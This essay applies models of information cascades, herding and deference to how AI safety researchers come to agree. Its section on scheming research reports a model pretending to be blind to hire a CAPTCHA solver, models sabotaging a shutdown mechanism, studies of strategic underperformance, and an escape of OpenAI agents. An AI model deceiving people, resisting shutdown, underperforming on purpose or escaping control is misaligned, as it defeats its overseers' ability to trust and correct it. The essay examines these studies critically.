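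Bikhchandani and colleagues review several models in which people can state exact beliefs or sometimes get very strong evidence. In all of them, the group never reaches certainty if each check takes even a small minimum effort. As the shared opinion gets more accurate, another check is less likely to change anyone's mind, and eventually it isn't worth the effort. The same thing happens if people can, with a little effort, ask a predecessor for their full belief and the reasons behind it, because eventually it is easier to copy the predecessor's choice. The hours it takes to read a long technical post are an example of this kind of effort.

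When checking takes effort, a group can even be less accurate than people who never hear from each other. Suppose that those who hear of Ann's verdict get it wrong 5% of the time, perhaps because they read a careless summary. If they copy what they heard, they are right 68% of the time. They would be right 70% of the time if they checked for themselves, but if two percentage points are not worth the effort, everyone will stay at 68%. They may still be content with this because it saves them the effort. If each person hears only from the one before, and each retelling has the same 5% error rate, accuracy falls to 62% after five retellings. The decline stops when accuracy is low enough that someone finds checking worthwhile again.

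In a group like this, people who disagree with the majority are more likely to be right than people who agree with it, because they are the ones who checked. The opposite is true in the basic cascade model, because people who follow the crowd have seen more choices than those who chose before the crowd formed. An outsider therefore needs to know how hard it is to check before deciding how much to trust a dissenter.

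Some alignment claims are very hard to check. Testing whether a training method still works on a larger model can take a team months, and some tests need training data or unreleased models that only the developer and the outsiders it invites can use. Redwood Research could investigate OpenAI's rogue agents because OpenAI invited it to. Researchers without access can't run such tests, so the claim will rest on one group's work however many people repeat it.

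But the model leaves out some reasons to check. It counts only the benefit of being right, while scientists can also build a reputation by showing that a famous result is wrong, and a funder can pay for a replication that nobody would do for their own benefit. High stakes are another reason to check. Someone who will release a system only if they are at least 90% sure of a safety method can't rely on Ann's 70%. They need at least three more endorsements than rejections from people who checked separately, which would make them 93% sure. The model therefore fits people who only need to judge which option is more likely to be right, such as a student choosing which method to work on, better than it fits people who have to be nearly certain.

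### A few people whom everyone watches

In a real field, nobody sees everyone else's choices. Most people follow a few colleagues and a few famous researchers. Adding famous researchers to the people they follow can do harm, even when people share their results as well as their choices.

Bala and Goyal (1996), in *Learning from Neighbors*, give an example with an endless line of people. Each person can use an old technique, which succeeds half the time, or a new one, which succeeds, say, 70% of the time if it is good and 30% if it is bad. The new technique is in fact good, and everyone starts out between 50% and 84% confident that it is, so everyone tries it. They then see their own result, those of their two neighbours, and those of five people whose results are visible to the whole line, whom Bala and Goyal call the "Royal Family".

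Suppose the new technique fails for all five royals. Everyone else has seen five failures and at most three successes, so even the most confident among them now thinks the technique is probably bad. Everyone goes back to the old one, and no further evidence about the new one ever appears. This happens even though 70% of the people in the line succeeded with it. The chance that all five royals fail is small, about 0.24%. But if people could see only their own results and their neighbours', they would be certain to settle on the better technique eventually, so also seeing the royals' results leaves them worse off.

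*Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998) shows that if everyone is connected to everyone else through some chain of observation, and the available options differ in quality, they will all end up choosing the same one. Agreement is therefore to be expected in a connected field, whether or not the field has found the right answer.

In a society with a "royal family", a few people whose results everyone sees, a wide enough range of initial opinions can keep people from permanently abandoning a better new technique. Somebody will be confident enough to continue with it after everyone has seen it fail five times, and their results will eventually bring the others back. Researchers who persist with an unfashionable approach may do the same for their field, although some of these approaches won't work.

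The people in this example learn from the results they see but draw no conclusions from others' choices. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2008) instead model people who reason perfectly and each see the choices of some set of earlier people. They call a group "excessively influential" if it is the only source, apart from their own evidence, for an unlimited number of others. Learning always fails in a network with such a group. If everyone hears only from the same five assessors, each right 70% of the time, then nobody ever has more than six pieces of evidence or can be right more than about 84% of the time, however large the field becomes.

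A group can be heard by everyone without being excessively influential. Suppose that each person sees the choices of one famous researcher and of one random earlier person. New evidence can still spread through the random links. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if private signals are unbounded, meaning that very strong evidence sometimes turns up, people will almost certainly make the right choice in the long run. People in this model know that the famous researcher has influenced everyone, and they allow for it.

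This allowance can be large. Suppose that Bob and Carol each heard only Ann before forming a view, and that Dan hears all three. Ann says 70%, and Bob and Carol each say about 84%. If Dan treats these as three separate pieces of evidence, he will put the odds at about 69 to 1. But Bob and Carol have already counted Ann's evidence, so he should multiply their odds and divide by hers, which gives about 13 to 1. The more confident Ann sounded, the less he should make of Bob's and Carol's confidence. He can do this calculation only if he knows who listened to whom.

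Learning can succeed even with bounded signals if a few people can't see anyone else's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a simple case in which the hundredth person has a 1 in 100 chance of seeing nobody, the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and so on, while the rest see all earlier choices. The people who see nobody have to follow their own signals. If those signals are right 70% of the time, 30% of these people will go against the crowd when it is right, and 70% will when it is wrong. Because such people keep appearing, the others can eventually tell from the rate of dissent whether the crowd is right. The survey calls the people who see nobody "sacrificial lambs" because they are right less often than those who learn from them.

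With these odds, only about seven of the first thousand people would be sacrificial lambs, so learning would be very slow. A field could create more of them on purpose, much as the first few people in Banerjee's queue could be kept from seeing anyone else's choice. If the field also recorded who they were, the majority of just seven would be right 87% of the time.

These theorems concern groups that grow without limit, so in a field as small as AI safety, learning is a matter of degree. The condition for failure best fits people outside the field, such as journalists and legislators, many of whom may hear about alignment only from the same few researchers. People in the field read more widely. In a model by Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, a network learns if nobody watches too many others and if everyone whom people watch also hears from them, directly or through a short chain. A researcher who answers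 critics in the comments comes closer to meeting the second condition than one who only gives interviews.

### Repeated averaging

People also change their minds gradually, as they keep hearing from each other. The standard simple model of this is Morris DeGroot's, from 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with an average of their own opinion and those of the people they listen to, using fixed weights. Under mild conditions, everyone ends up with the same opinion, which is a weighted average of the opinions they started with. A person's weight in that average measures their influence.

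Suppose there is one leader and a hundred followers. The leader puts 0.9 weight on her own opinion and 0.1 on the followers' average. Each follower puts half the weight on their own opinion and half on hers. A person's influence is the sum, over everyone who listens to them (including themselves), of the listener's influence times the weight that the listener gives them. If the leader's influence is L and the followers' combined influence is F, then

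L = 0.9L + 0.5F,

so L is five times F. The leader has 5/6 of the influence, or about 83%, and the hundred followers share the remaining 17%. These totals would be the same with ten followers or ten thousand.

Suppose a leader and their followers are estimating the chance that a safety method will fail. The leader starts at 20%, while the followers' initial estimates fall between 40% and 80% and average 60%.

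| Round | Leader | Followers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 24% | 40% |
| 2 | 25.6% | 32% |
| 3 | 26.2% | 28.8% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 27.5% |
| Eventually | 26.7% | 26.7% |

The followers also come to agree with each other, because the differences between them halve every round. After five rounds, all 101 people are within about one percentage point of each other, and their final figure is far from what most of them first thought.

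If everyone's first estimate was equally good and their errors were independent, the final consensus has a typical error about 83% as large as one person's, while a simple average of the 101 first estimates would have had an error a tenth as large. The weights make more sense if the leader knows more, but with a hundred followers, the consensus beats the simple average only if her typical error is less than about an eighth of a follower's.

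A leader can have too much influence without being stubborn. If she gives each follower's opinion the same weight as her own, but each follower listens only to her and to themselves, she still has a third of the total influence. In 2010, Golub and Jackson studied networks like this one, in which people give equal weight to everyone they are connected to. As Bikhchandani and colleagues report, Golub and Jackson found that a large group's opinion gets arbitrarily close to the truth as long as nobody has too large a share of the connections.

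Under DeGroot's rule, people mistakenly treat an opinion as new evidence each time they hear it. In the second round, a follower averages in the leader's view again, even though it is mostly unchanged from the first. People could do much better by using Bayes' rule and keeping track of where each opinion came from. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel considered a case in which everyone starts with a noisy measurement of some quantity and then repeatedly hears their neighbours' exact estimates. Whatever the shape of the network, perfect reasoners end up with the estimate they would have made if all the measurements had been public. So a leader with a large audience does harm here only if people lose track of what they have already counted.

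Real researchers are somewhere in between. They know that a colleague who repeats a claim has not given them a second reason to believe it, but they can count the same evidence more than once when the claim comes through other people. The model also leaves out that researchers stop listening to people who turn out to be wrong, and that new experimental results arrive while they talk. DeGroot's rule predicts that disagreement will disappear, but Leike and Garriga-Alonso work on the same problem and still disagree about how much of it remains. The rule might better describe a small group that talks constantly, such as the staff of one organisation, than the field as a whole.

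### Groups that keep learning and stay wrong

Even people who reason perfectly can learn poorly from one another if they see only each other's choices. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) models a group whose members get new private evidence in every round, choose an action, and then see what all the others chose. They reason perfectly, have no wish to conform, and aim to make the best choice in each round. Their own evidence keeps growing, so they will all be right in the end, and the only question is how fast they get there.

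In the long run, the chance that someone working alone is wrong falls by a constant factor per round. Over a period in which it falls by a factor of 10, the chance of error for four people who pooled their evidence would fall by a factor of 10,000, and for a hundred people by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. But if people see only each other's choices, and their evidence has normally distributed (bell-curve) errors, the chance of error falls by a factor of at most 10,000, however many people there are. In the long run, then, such a group of any size is more likely to be wrong than four people who share their evidence. In a group of a hundred, at most 4% of the private evidence has any effect on the others. With other kinds of evidence there is still a limit, though it may not be four people.

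An early consensus is hard to break. Suppose everyone happens to choose the wrong answer in the first few rounds. Each person sees that the others agree, so they will dissent only if their own evidence against the consensus is strong. When nobody dissents, everyone learns that nobody else had strong enough evidence either, and becomes slightly more confident in the consensus. They then need even stronger evidence to dissent in the next round. Everyone's private evidence against the consensus keeps growing, but the amount they need in order to dissent grows too.

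If a wrong consensus of this kind lasts long enough, there will almost certainly be a time when every member's own evidence strongly favours the right answer and they all still choose the wrong one. This doesn't happen in the basic cascade model, where each follower gets only one signal and some of those signals are wrong whenever the cascade is wrong.

Harel and colleagues also consider very large groups in which each person's evidence is weak, but the group's combined evidence in each round is as good as one fairly informative measurement. If the members pooled their evidence, they would be right 84% of the time after one round and 98% after four. If they see only each other's choices, they will almost certainly stay with the first round's majority for many rounds, and that majority is right at most 84% of the time.

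This model is closer to research than the ones in which people choose once, because researchers return to the same questions for years and collect new evidence. But it assumes that people reveal only which of a few options they chose. Alignment researchers publish much of their evidence, and teams within a company share more of it with each other, so the loss should be smaller than in the model. They are least likely to publish evidence that doesn't make a paper, such as a failed experiment or a feeling that a method works less well than its reputation suggests. If a hundred people each had a few such doubts about a popular method, perhaps none of them would have enough evidence to speak up against the rest.

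A survey could reveal a mistaken consensus by asking researchers what their own evidence suggests, not only what they believe. In a group like the one in the model, after a long wrong consensus, every all-things-considered view is wrong but nearly every independent impression is right.

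## Other reasons why researchers agree

In the models discussed so far, people agree because they learn from one another. Researchers can also agree without having learned from one another, or agree publicly while several of them privately disagree. An outsider who mistakes these cases for cascades will often propose the wrong remedy.

To tell the causes apart, it helps to ask whether researchers' verdicts would change if they could see each other's evidence, if their answers were anonymous, if the leading voice had said the opposite, or if the field had recruited people differently. In a cascade, seeing the evidence could change verdicts because it would reveal the followers' own signals, and verdicts would change if an early leader had said the opposite. Anonymity would make no difference, because followers sincerely believe what they say. Recruitment wouldn't matter much, since any group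 of careful people can fall into a cascade.

### Agreement without influence

People can agree without copying one another because they have seen the same evidence, as when a thousand people read the same thermometer. Devenow and Welch (1996) make this point about investors, who may all buy the same "hot" stocks because the same news reached them. Agreement of this kind is as good as the evidence behind it. If the thermometer is broken, all thousand readings are wrong, and more readings won't help.

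Selection is harder to spot. Most mountaineers probably think climbing is worth the risk, because people who think otherwise don't become mountaineers. Many AI safety researchers likewise joined the field because they already thought AI was dangerous. Each may have examined the arguments carefully and reached an independent view, but people who found the same arguments unconvincing mostly work on something else.

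Selection also happens when people leave the field. If those who think most of the work is done leave, as Garriga-Alonso did, those who stay will be more worried, on average, than everyone who has studied the question.

### Protecting a reputation

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who ignore their own good information and copy other managers' investments because they care more about looking competent to future employers than about the return. Economists call this *reputational herding*.

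Suppose half of all assessors are able and right 90% of the time, while the other half guess and are right 50% of the time. The average assessor is right 70% of the time. Nobody knows which kind an assessor is, so others judge them by their record. One correct verdict raises the chance that an assessor is able from 50% to 64%, and one wrong verdict lowers it to 17%.

Suppose a safety method has a 55% chance of working before anyone tests it. Ann endorses it, but Bob's evidence is negative. The two cancel, so Bob is back at 55%. If he wants his verdict to be right, he should endorse the method, because it is still more likely to work than not. He would also have endorsed it if his evidence had been positive, so others can't tell from his verdict which evidence he had.

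So far this looks just like a cascade. But suppose a company will use the verdict to decide whether to release a system, and that releasing it with a method that fails is twice as bad as holding it back with a method that works. Release then makes sense only if the method has more than a 67% chance of working. If Bob cared about the outcome, he would say no with negative evidence, which puts him at 55%, and yes with positive evidence, which would put him at 87%. His verdict would then reveal his evidence. Because he cares about his record, he says yes in both cases.

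Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required able people to make the same mistakes. If they do, contradicting a colleague suggests that one of the two is guessing, and being wrong together is less embarrassing. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that in a symmetric model like this one, shared errors are necessary only if the starting odds are exactly even. Otherwise people herd, as Bob does, even when their errors are independent, though shared errors strengthen the tendency.

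### Hiding a private view

Bob says what he thinks is more likely to be true, but other people say things they don't believe. The economist Timur Kuran calls misstating what one wants because of social pressure *preference falsification*. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) adds *knowledge falsification*, which is misstating what one knows. Its example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on a chemical waste dump. Officials there might endorse alarming reports while knowing of data that cast doubt on them, and support a relocation plan they privately thought ludicrous. A secret ballot would show how their private views differed from their public ones.

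Kuran and Sunstein note that people go along not only out of fear of punishment but sometimes to avoid having to explain themselves, since dissenters have to justify their views at length. Some even criticise people they agree with. Each person who conforms adds to the pressure on the next, which produces a *reputational cascade*.

In AI companies, some of the pressure comes through formal review. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer a large staff of policy, communications and legal people who combed through research papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected trouble avoided some projects. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These accounts come from former employees of one company, but if they are accurate, its publications will look more optimistic and more unanimous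 than its staff are.

When people hide their views, the result can be *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group privately reject a view but believe that most of the others hold it. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) comes closest to measuring this in AI safety. About 125 alignment researchers gave their own views on various questions and predicted what the community thought. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did. They also wrongly expected colleagues to see safety work and work on making AI more capable as incompatible.

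The same researchers predicted very well which research directions their colleagues found promising, so they did not generally misjudge their colleagues' views. It is also unclear whether the mistaken predictions kept anyone quiet. People who expect AGI soon may simply write about it more. Berg and colleagues also recruited nearly all their respondents through LessWrong, so the survey covers only part of the field.

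### Close groups, vivid stories and joint decisions

The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the word *groupthink* in his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*, about American foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. He used it for what happens when members of a close-knit group want unanimity so much that they stop appraising alternatives realistically. They may suppress doubts, rationalise away warnings and put pressure on anyone who objects. Unlike people in a cascade, who would welcome a look at others' evidence, members of such a group may explain away evidence that contradicts their view.

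AI safety has some of the conditions for groupthink. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or romantic partners in the same office or at one of the leading AI companies. But closeness alone doesn't establish groupthink, since many close-knit groups argue constantly.

Kuran and Sunstein coined the term *availability cascade* for a process that combines learning from others and concern for reputation with a mental shortcut, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When many people talk about a danger, examples come to mind more easily, so the danger seems more likely and more people talk about it. Kuran and Sunstein contrast industrial waste dumps, which Americans fear and the media cover heavily, with deer, which Americans picture as harmless even though collisions with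 them killed about 100 people in 1996.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, offers two possible explanations, an availability cascade and existing public anger about data centres. He stresses that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right. Hubinger gave his extinction estimate while publicly backing Coxon. Coxon's post may explain why Hubinger spoke then, but Hubinger had published his reasons for worrying the year before.

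People also go along with decisions they disagree with because acting together matters more than choosing the best option. Ten laboratories might all use the same safety test so that their results are comparable, although four of them think another test is better. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2003) distinguishes cases where one person's payoff depends on what others do from cases where people learn from others. The four laboratories have no reason to hide their disagreement and would probably mention it if asked. An outsider would be wrong to conclude from the shared test that all ten laboratories think it is the best one.

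The table shows whether each change would probably alter what people say, in a typical case.

| Cause of agreement | If they saw each other's evidence | If answers were anonymous | If the leader had said the opposite | If the field had recruited differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shared public evidence | No | No | No | No |
| Selection into the field | No | No | No | Yes |
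| Reputational herding | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preference falsification | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pluralistic ignorance | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Groupthink | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Availability cascade | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Coordination | No | No | Yes | No |

Publishing the results of an anonymous poll addresses both preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance, because the two usually occur together. People hide their views, others take their public statements at face value, and the misunderstanding gives everyone a reason to keep hiding. When people agree in order to coordinate, the poll has to ask what they would choose if nobody else's choice depended on theirs.

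### Ten researchers, four explanations

Suppose ten researchers all say that a method for controlling AI systems works. Before hearing from them, an outsider gives the method a 50% chance of working and knows that each researcher's own tests are right 70% of the time.

Ten researchers may agree that a method works because they all rely on the same published experiment, of a kind that is right 90% of the time. Even if each has read it carefully and none has copied another, the odds that the method works are 9 to 1, the same as if one person had read it. Only a different experiment can raise those odds.

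Ten researchers may also agree that a method works because the first two tested and endorsed it and the other eight followed them, even though they had run their own tests. In this information cascade, the odds that the method works are about 3 to 1. If it fails, five or six of the eight probably have results against it, and they would gladly share them if asked what their tests showed.

In another case, all ten researchers tested the method and six found that it fails, but all ten say it works because the head of their laboratory has built her career on it. They would have said so whatever they had found, so an outsider who knows about the pressure should stay at even odds. If the outsider could see all ten results, the probability that the method works would fall to about 16%. A secret ballot asking for each person's own findings would reveal the six negative results.

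The ten may instead have joined a programme to develop the method because they had already tested it and liked the results. In that case they are sincere, and none has deferred to anyone. But the weight of their agreement depends on how many people tested the method and did not join. If sixteen people tested it, and ten found that it works and six that it doesn't, the odds are about 30 to 1 that it works. If twenty-five people tested it, and fifteen found that it doesn't work, the odds are about 69 to 1 against. The ten look the same in both cases, so an outsider has to find the people who tested the method and did not join.

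The wrong remedy can do harm. In a secret ballot on whether the method works, the ten people in the cascade would sincerely endorse it, and their votes would look like confirmation. Asking the programme's members for their independent impressions would have the same effect. If the laboratory's staff had to publish their evidence under their own names, they might publish only the four favourable results.

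In practice, several causes can operate at once. Kuran and Sunstein think cascades driven purely by information are the exception, since people almost always feel some social pressure.

### Chimpanzees and scheming

A dispute about AI "scheming" shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. Researchers say an AI system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

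The ape research began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But he recorded the sessions and counted the signs, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs, nearly all of them requests for an orange. Funders withdrew after Terrace published his analysis.

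Summerfield and colleagues, who all worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that scheming research has similar faults. They say researchers rely on anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, rarely state what would count as evidence, and describe models in language that fits human minds. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and then reported that models can strategically underperform, but the result might show only that models follow instructions.

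The critics' evidence for groupthink is much thinner than their evidence for weak methods. They observe that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers, that these authors belong to a tight-knit community that expects very powerful AI soon, and that worried people tend to over-interpret signs of danger. They did not survey the authors, count the overlaps or compare how outsiders interpret the same results. Selection explains their observations at least as well, because people who expected scheming were the ones who went looking for it. Shared evidence could also explain the agreement. By the critics' own account, the field has high standards for releasing data and code, so readers can often check a result without trusting its authors.

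One well-known story looks more like an availability cascade. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its model GPT-4 had tried to hire a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps out bots, and had pretended to be blind. People who repeated the story often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot see how much the researcher helped.

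Summerfield and colleagues also concede that many or even most researchers may not privately believe that current models scheme, although their papers are worded as if they did. If so, the researchers agreed more in print than in private. That would be a problem of exaggeration or social pressure rather than groupthink, since people affected by groupthink believe what they say. An anonymous poll of the authors could have tested this.

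The published reactions don't look like those of a group that automatically defends its own work. One researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and largely agreed with its points about anecdotes and controls. He defended some demonstrations without controls, arguing that a single failure is enough to disprove a claim that a model always behaves well. He rejected the complaint about language because, he said, a model can play a character that has beliefs and goals, and users mostly deal with that character. His reply didn't address the warning about groupthink.

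Others rechecked specific claims. Schlatter and colleagues had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, safety researchers at Google DeepMind, traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish their task. They belong to the same community as the people they corrected. Similarly, *Scheming in the wild* (2026) lists researchers who built and ran some of the scheming experiments among the critics of the experiments' methods. This counts against a strong version of the groupthink charge, though the community may still have been too quick to accept the results at first.

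Shared tools may explain some of the agreement better than deference does. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) examines studies of "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples then misbehaves more widely. Many of these studies test models on about fifty questions, or even fewer than ten, and use another AI model as the judge. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless examples of unpopular aesthetic tastes, and 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. Ten teams that use the same questions and similar judges can therefore agree and share an error without deferring to one another, and they would need different questions or judges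 to detect it.

Evidence from outside the laboratory would help for the same reason, and *Scheming in the wild* proposes monitoring real incidents. Since the ape comparison appeared, researchers have had at least one serious case that nobody designed as a demonstration, the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

### What junior staff keep to themselves

Junior researchers may see problems that their seniors miss, and they have the most to lose by saying so. In April 2026, *"Prestige Tax"* (James-Hartree, 2026) asked junior staff at AI safety organisations to fill in an anonymous survey about what they hold back, why, and how much it matters. No results seem to have appeared.

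The appeal cites a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin for the claim that 85% of employees withheld important information from supervisors out of fear. That overstates the finding. The researchers interviewed forty people, and 85% of them recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern. The study doesn't show how often this happens or whether it happens in AI safety.

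The question about reasons is the most useful part of the survey. James-Hartree lists reputational risk, fear of wasting a senior colleague's time, and lack of confidence. A junior researcher who fears for their reputation is hiding a view, and anonymity should bring it out. A researcher who lacks confidence may have concluded, as Carol did, that the senior person is probably right. That researcher will sincerely say yes if asked anonymously whether a method works, so the question has to be about their own results.

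## When it is right to defer

Most followers in the models so far were right to follow, in the sense that they would have been wrong more often on their own. The general argument for deferring is similar. Nobody has time to master every question, and on most questions somebody else knows more, so people will hold more accurate beliefs if they adopt the views of those who know more.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) takes this argument about as far as it can go. Lewis, who was working on catastrophic biological risks at the time, argues for what he calls *epistemic modesty*: on nearly every question, people should believe whatever their equals and superiors on that question believe on balance, and give their own opinion no more weight than that of any one equal. Each step of his argument is open to objections.

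### Others know more

Lewis compares a layperson's judgment to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who can see the clock learns nothing more about the time by checking the sundial. His rule is to find the people most likely to know, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. Critics who dismiss the experts as biased must also show that they would do better themselves.

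But people trust atomic clocks because they have checked them many times. Nobody can check alignment researchers' most important claims that way, because those claims are about systems that don't exist yet. People who train today's models know far more about them than outsiders do, but it is less clear how much this helps them predict what later models will do.

It can also be hard to tell who the experts are. Lewis gives an example from the engineer Eric Drexler. Someone in the early 1940s who asked whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible would probably have heard "no" from experts on explosives and "yes" from the physicists on the Manhattan Project. To know whom to believe, they would have had to see that the question was about physics. Similarly, the relevant experts on when AI will automate AI research could be machine-learning researchers, economists or professional forecasters,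 and choosing between them takes some understanding of the subject. Lewis suggests looking for people who have heard both sides. If some explosives experts changed their minds after talking to physicists, or if governments with access to both groups backed the physicists, even an outsider who understood neither subject would have some evidence that the physicists were right.

### Nobody can master every question

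Hardly anyone denies this. The dispute is about whether it excuses people for deferring on the questions that their own work depends on.

In November 2025 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at MIRI, wrote that people trying to reduce the risk from AI seemed to have put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build artificial general intelligence. He blamed this partly on their deference to Yudkowsky, whom he had himself followed into decision theory and still considered the best strategic thinker on the subject. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, replied that several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgments had looked like mistakes at the time, and that he had argued against them in posts and comments. He said that anyone planning to spend a career on AI risk could have become an expert on those questions first.

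Benson-Tilsen answered that each question was hard enough to fill a career, and that he couldn't have mastered them when he was starting out. He also objected that he had never defended deferring to Yudkowsky, and had argued that it did harm even though Yudkowsky was the best person to defer to. Dai accepted that he had partly misunderstood the post, but still asked whether Benson-Tilsen and others had deferred because of their age, human nature, or the fact that an organisation founded by Yudkowsky paid them. Benson-Tilsen said that age and human nature both played a part, but that he had taken the salary as a reason to defer less.

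Benson-Tilsen and Dai disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Benson-Tilsen had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer and to become experts on key questions. In his view people can't avoid deferring, but they can choose which questions to stop deferring on, and in what order. That seems right for a student who has just arrived. Dai's objection is harder to answer for someone who has spent five years in the field and still takes its basic strategy on trust. Dai's old posts show that the doubts were public at the time, but a newcomer might not have been able to tell them apart from mistaken criticisms of Yudkowsky.

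A commenter on Benson-Tilsen (2022), *Dangers of deference*, suggested that researchers who want to find new ideas should defer about what is worth investigating, but not about the answer. If a colleague they trust holds a surprising view, they would make a note to look into it and keep their own opinion in the meantime. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a better place to defer.

### Adopting their view makes people more accurate

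Lewis's main argument for this step concerns two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They have told each other all their reasons and still disagree. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows how reliable they both are, so his best estimate is 60%. If they argued about ten thousand trees, Oliver would do better by always averaging their estimates than by always siding with Adam. Adam has no better reason than Oliver to side with Adam, so he should say 60% too. If he moves back towards 80% because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he is counting the leaves twice, since he already took them into account when he reached 80%.

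Averaging people's estimates can give a badly wrong answer when they have different evidence. Lewis quotes an example by Hal Finney, in which someone flips two coins out of sight. One person learns that the first coin landed heads, and another learns that the second did, so each says there is a 50% chance that both are heads. Either of them would have said 0% after seeing tails, so once they hear each other's figure, they can be certain that both coins landed heads, even though their estimates average to 50%.

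Suppose Adam and Beatrice both start with odds of 1 to 6 that a safety method works. Adam's experiment multiplies the odds by 12, which puts him at 67%, and Beatrice's separate experiment multiplies them by 3, which puts her at 33%. Together the two experiments bring the odds to 6 to 1, or 86%. Adam should therefore become more confident after hearing from Beatrice, even though she is less confident than he is. Averaging their estimates would instead lower his to 50%. Averaging is appropriate when people interpret the same evidence differently. Researchers usually have a mixture of shared and separate evidence, and someone who hears only their final estimates can't tell how much of each they have.

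Modesty also seems to undermine itself. Lewis admits that most philosophers who study disagreement reject a view as strong as his, so a modest person should apparently give it up. He answers that one should be modest about everything except modesty, which he concedes is inelegant. He points out that other theories of how to form beliefs have similar problems when applied to themselves.

Averaging advisers' predictions can lead to bad decisions, even when the average is accurate. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, AI researcher Ngo (2022) imagines a student who asks two advisers whether to apply to MIT. One thinks she will probably get in but regret going, and the other thinks she will probably be rejected but would love it there. If "probably" means 90%, both advisers give her a 9% chance of getting in and being happy. But if she averages their answers to each question separately,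 she gets a 50% chance of admission and a 50% chance of happiness, which multiply to 25%, a more optimistic estimate than either adviser's. Ngo concludes that people should work out what each adviser would have them do, then look for a compromise between the recommendations.

Beliefs adopted from other people also go out of date. In *Dangers of deference*, Benson-Tilsen points out that a person who adopts a conclusion without the reasons behind it can't tell which new evidence should change it. Someone who took a forecast from an expert in 2022 may still be repeating it long after the expert has revised it.

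### Deferring about what to do

In 2022, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher active in effective altruism, distinguished between deferring because someone knows better and deferring because of a social or formal obligation. A visitor who asks a local where to get good coffee is doing the first. An employee who installs a fire alarm because the boss says so is deferring to authority, even if they privately think the alarm is unnecessary.

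Large projects need this second kind of deference. The engineers on a big software project will never all agree on its design, so somebody has to decide and the others have to work on that basis, though they can still say they would have chosen differently. Cotton-Barratt thinks effective altruists, who value independent thought, are too reluctant to ask people to follow instructions they disagree with. Groups then press their members to share the leaders' beliefs instead, which coordinates them less well and damages their judgment.

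People can act on an assumption without believing it. Suppose the head of a laboratory tells two hundred staff to plan as if human-level AI will arrive by 2030. After a year of planning around that date, many of them may have come to believe it, and a survey would then count each of their forecasts separately even though they all came from one instruction. People also infer beliefs from what leaders do. Benson-Tilsen notes that if a leader acts for public relations reasons, followers may adopt a belief that the leader never held. Cotton-Barratt suggests that groups state their working assumptions openly, without asking anyone to believe them.

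### More accurate people, a less accurate group

Even when people defer for good reasons, they can make themselves more accurate and their group less accurate. Suppose a hundred people look at a cow and guess its weight aloud, one after another. Their impressions of the cow are independent and equally reliable. Each person announces a mixture of their own impression and the average of all earlier guesses. The table shows typical errors as a share of the error one person would make alone.

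| Weight that people give to earlier guesses | Error of the hundredth person's guess | Error of the average of all hundred guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 51% | 15% |
| 80% | 40% | 44% |

When people give the earlier guesses 80% of the weight, the hundredth person gains by deferring, since her error would be two and a half times as large if she ignored the others. But the average of all hundred guesses is only as accurate as the average of about five independent ones. If everyone first announced what they saw and adjusted their estimates afterwards, both the group's average and each person's final estimate would have an error of about 10%.

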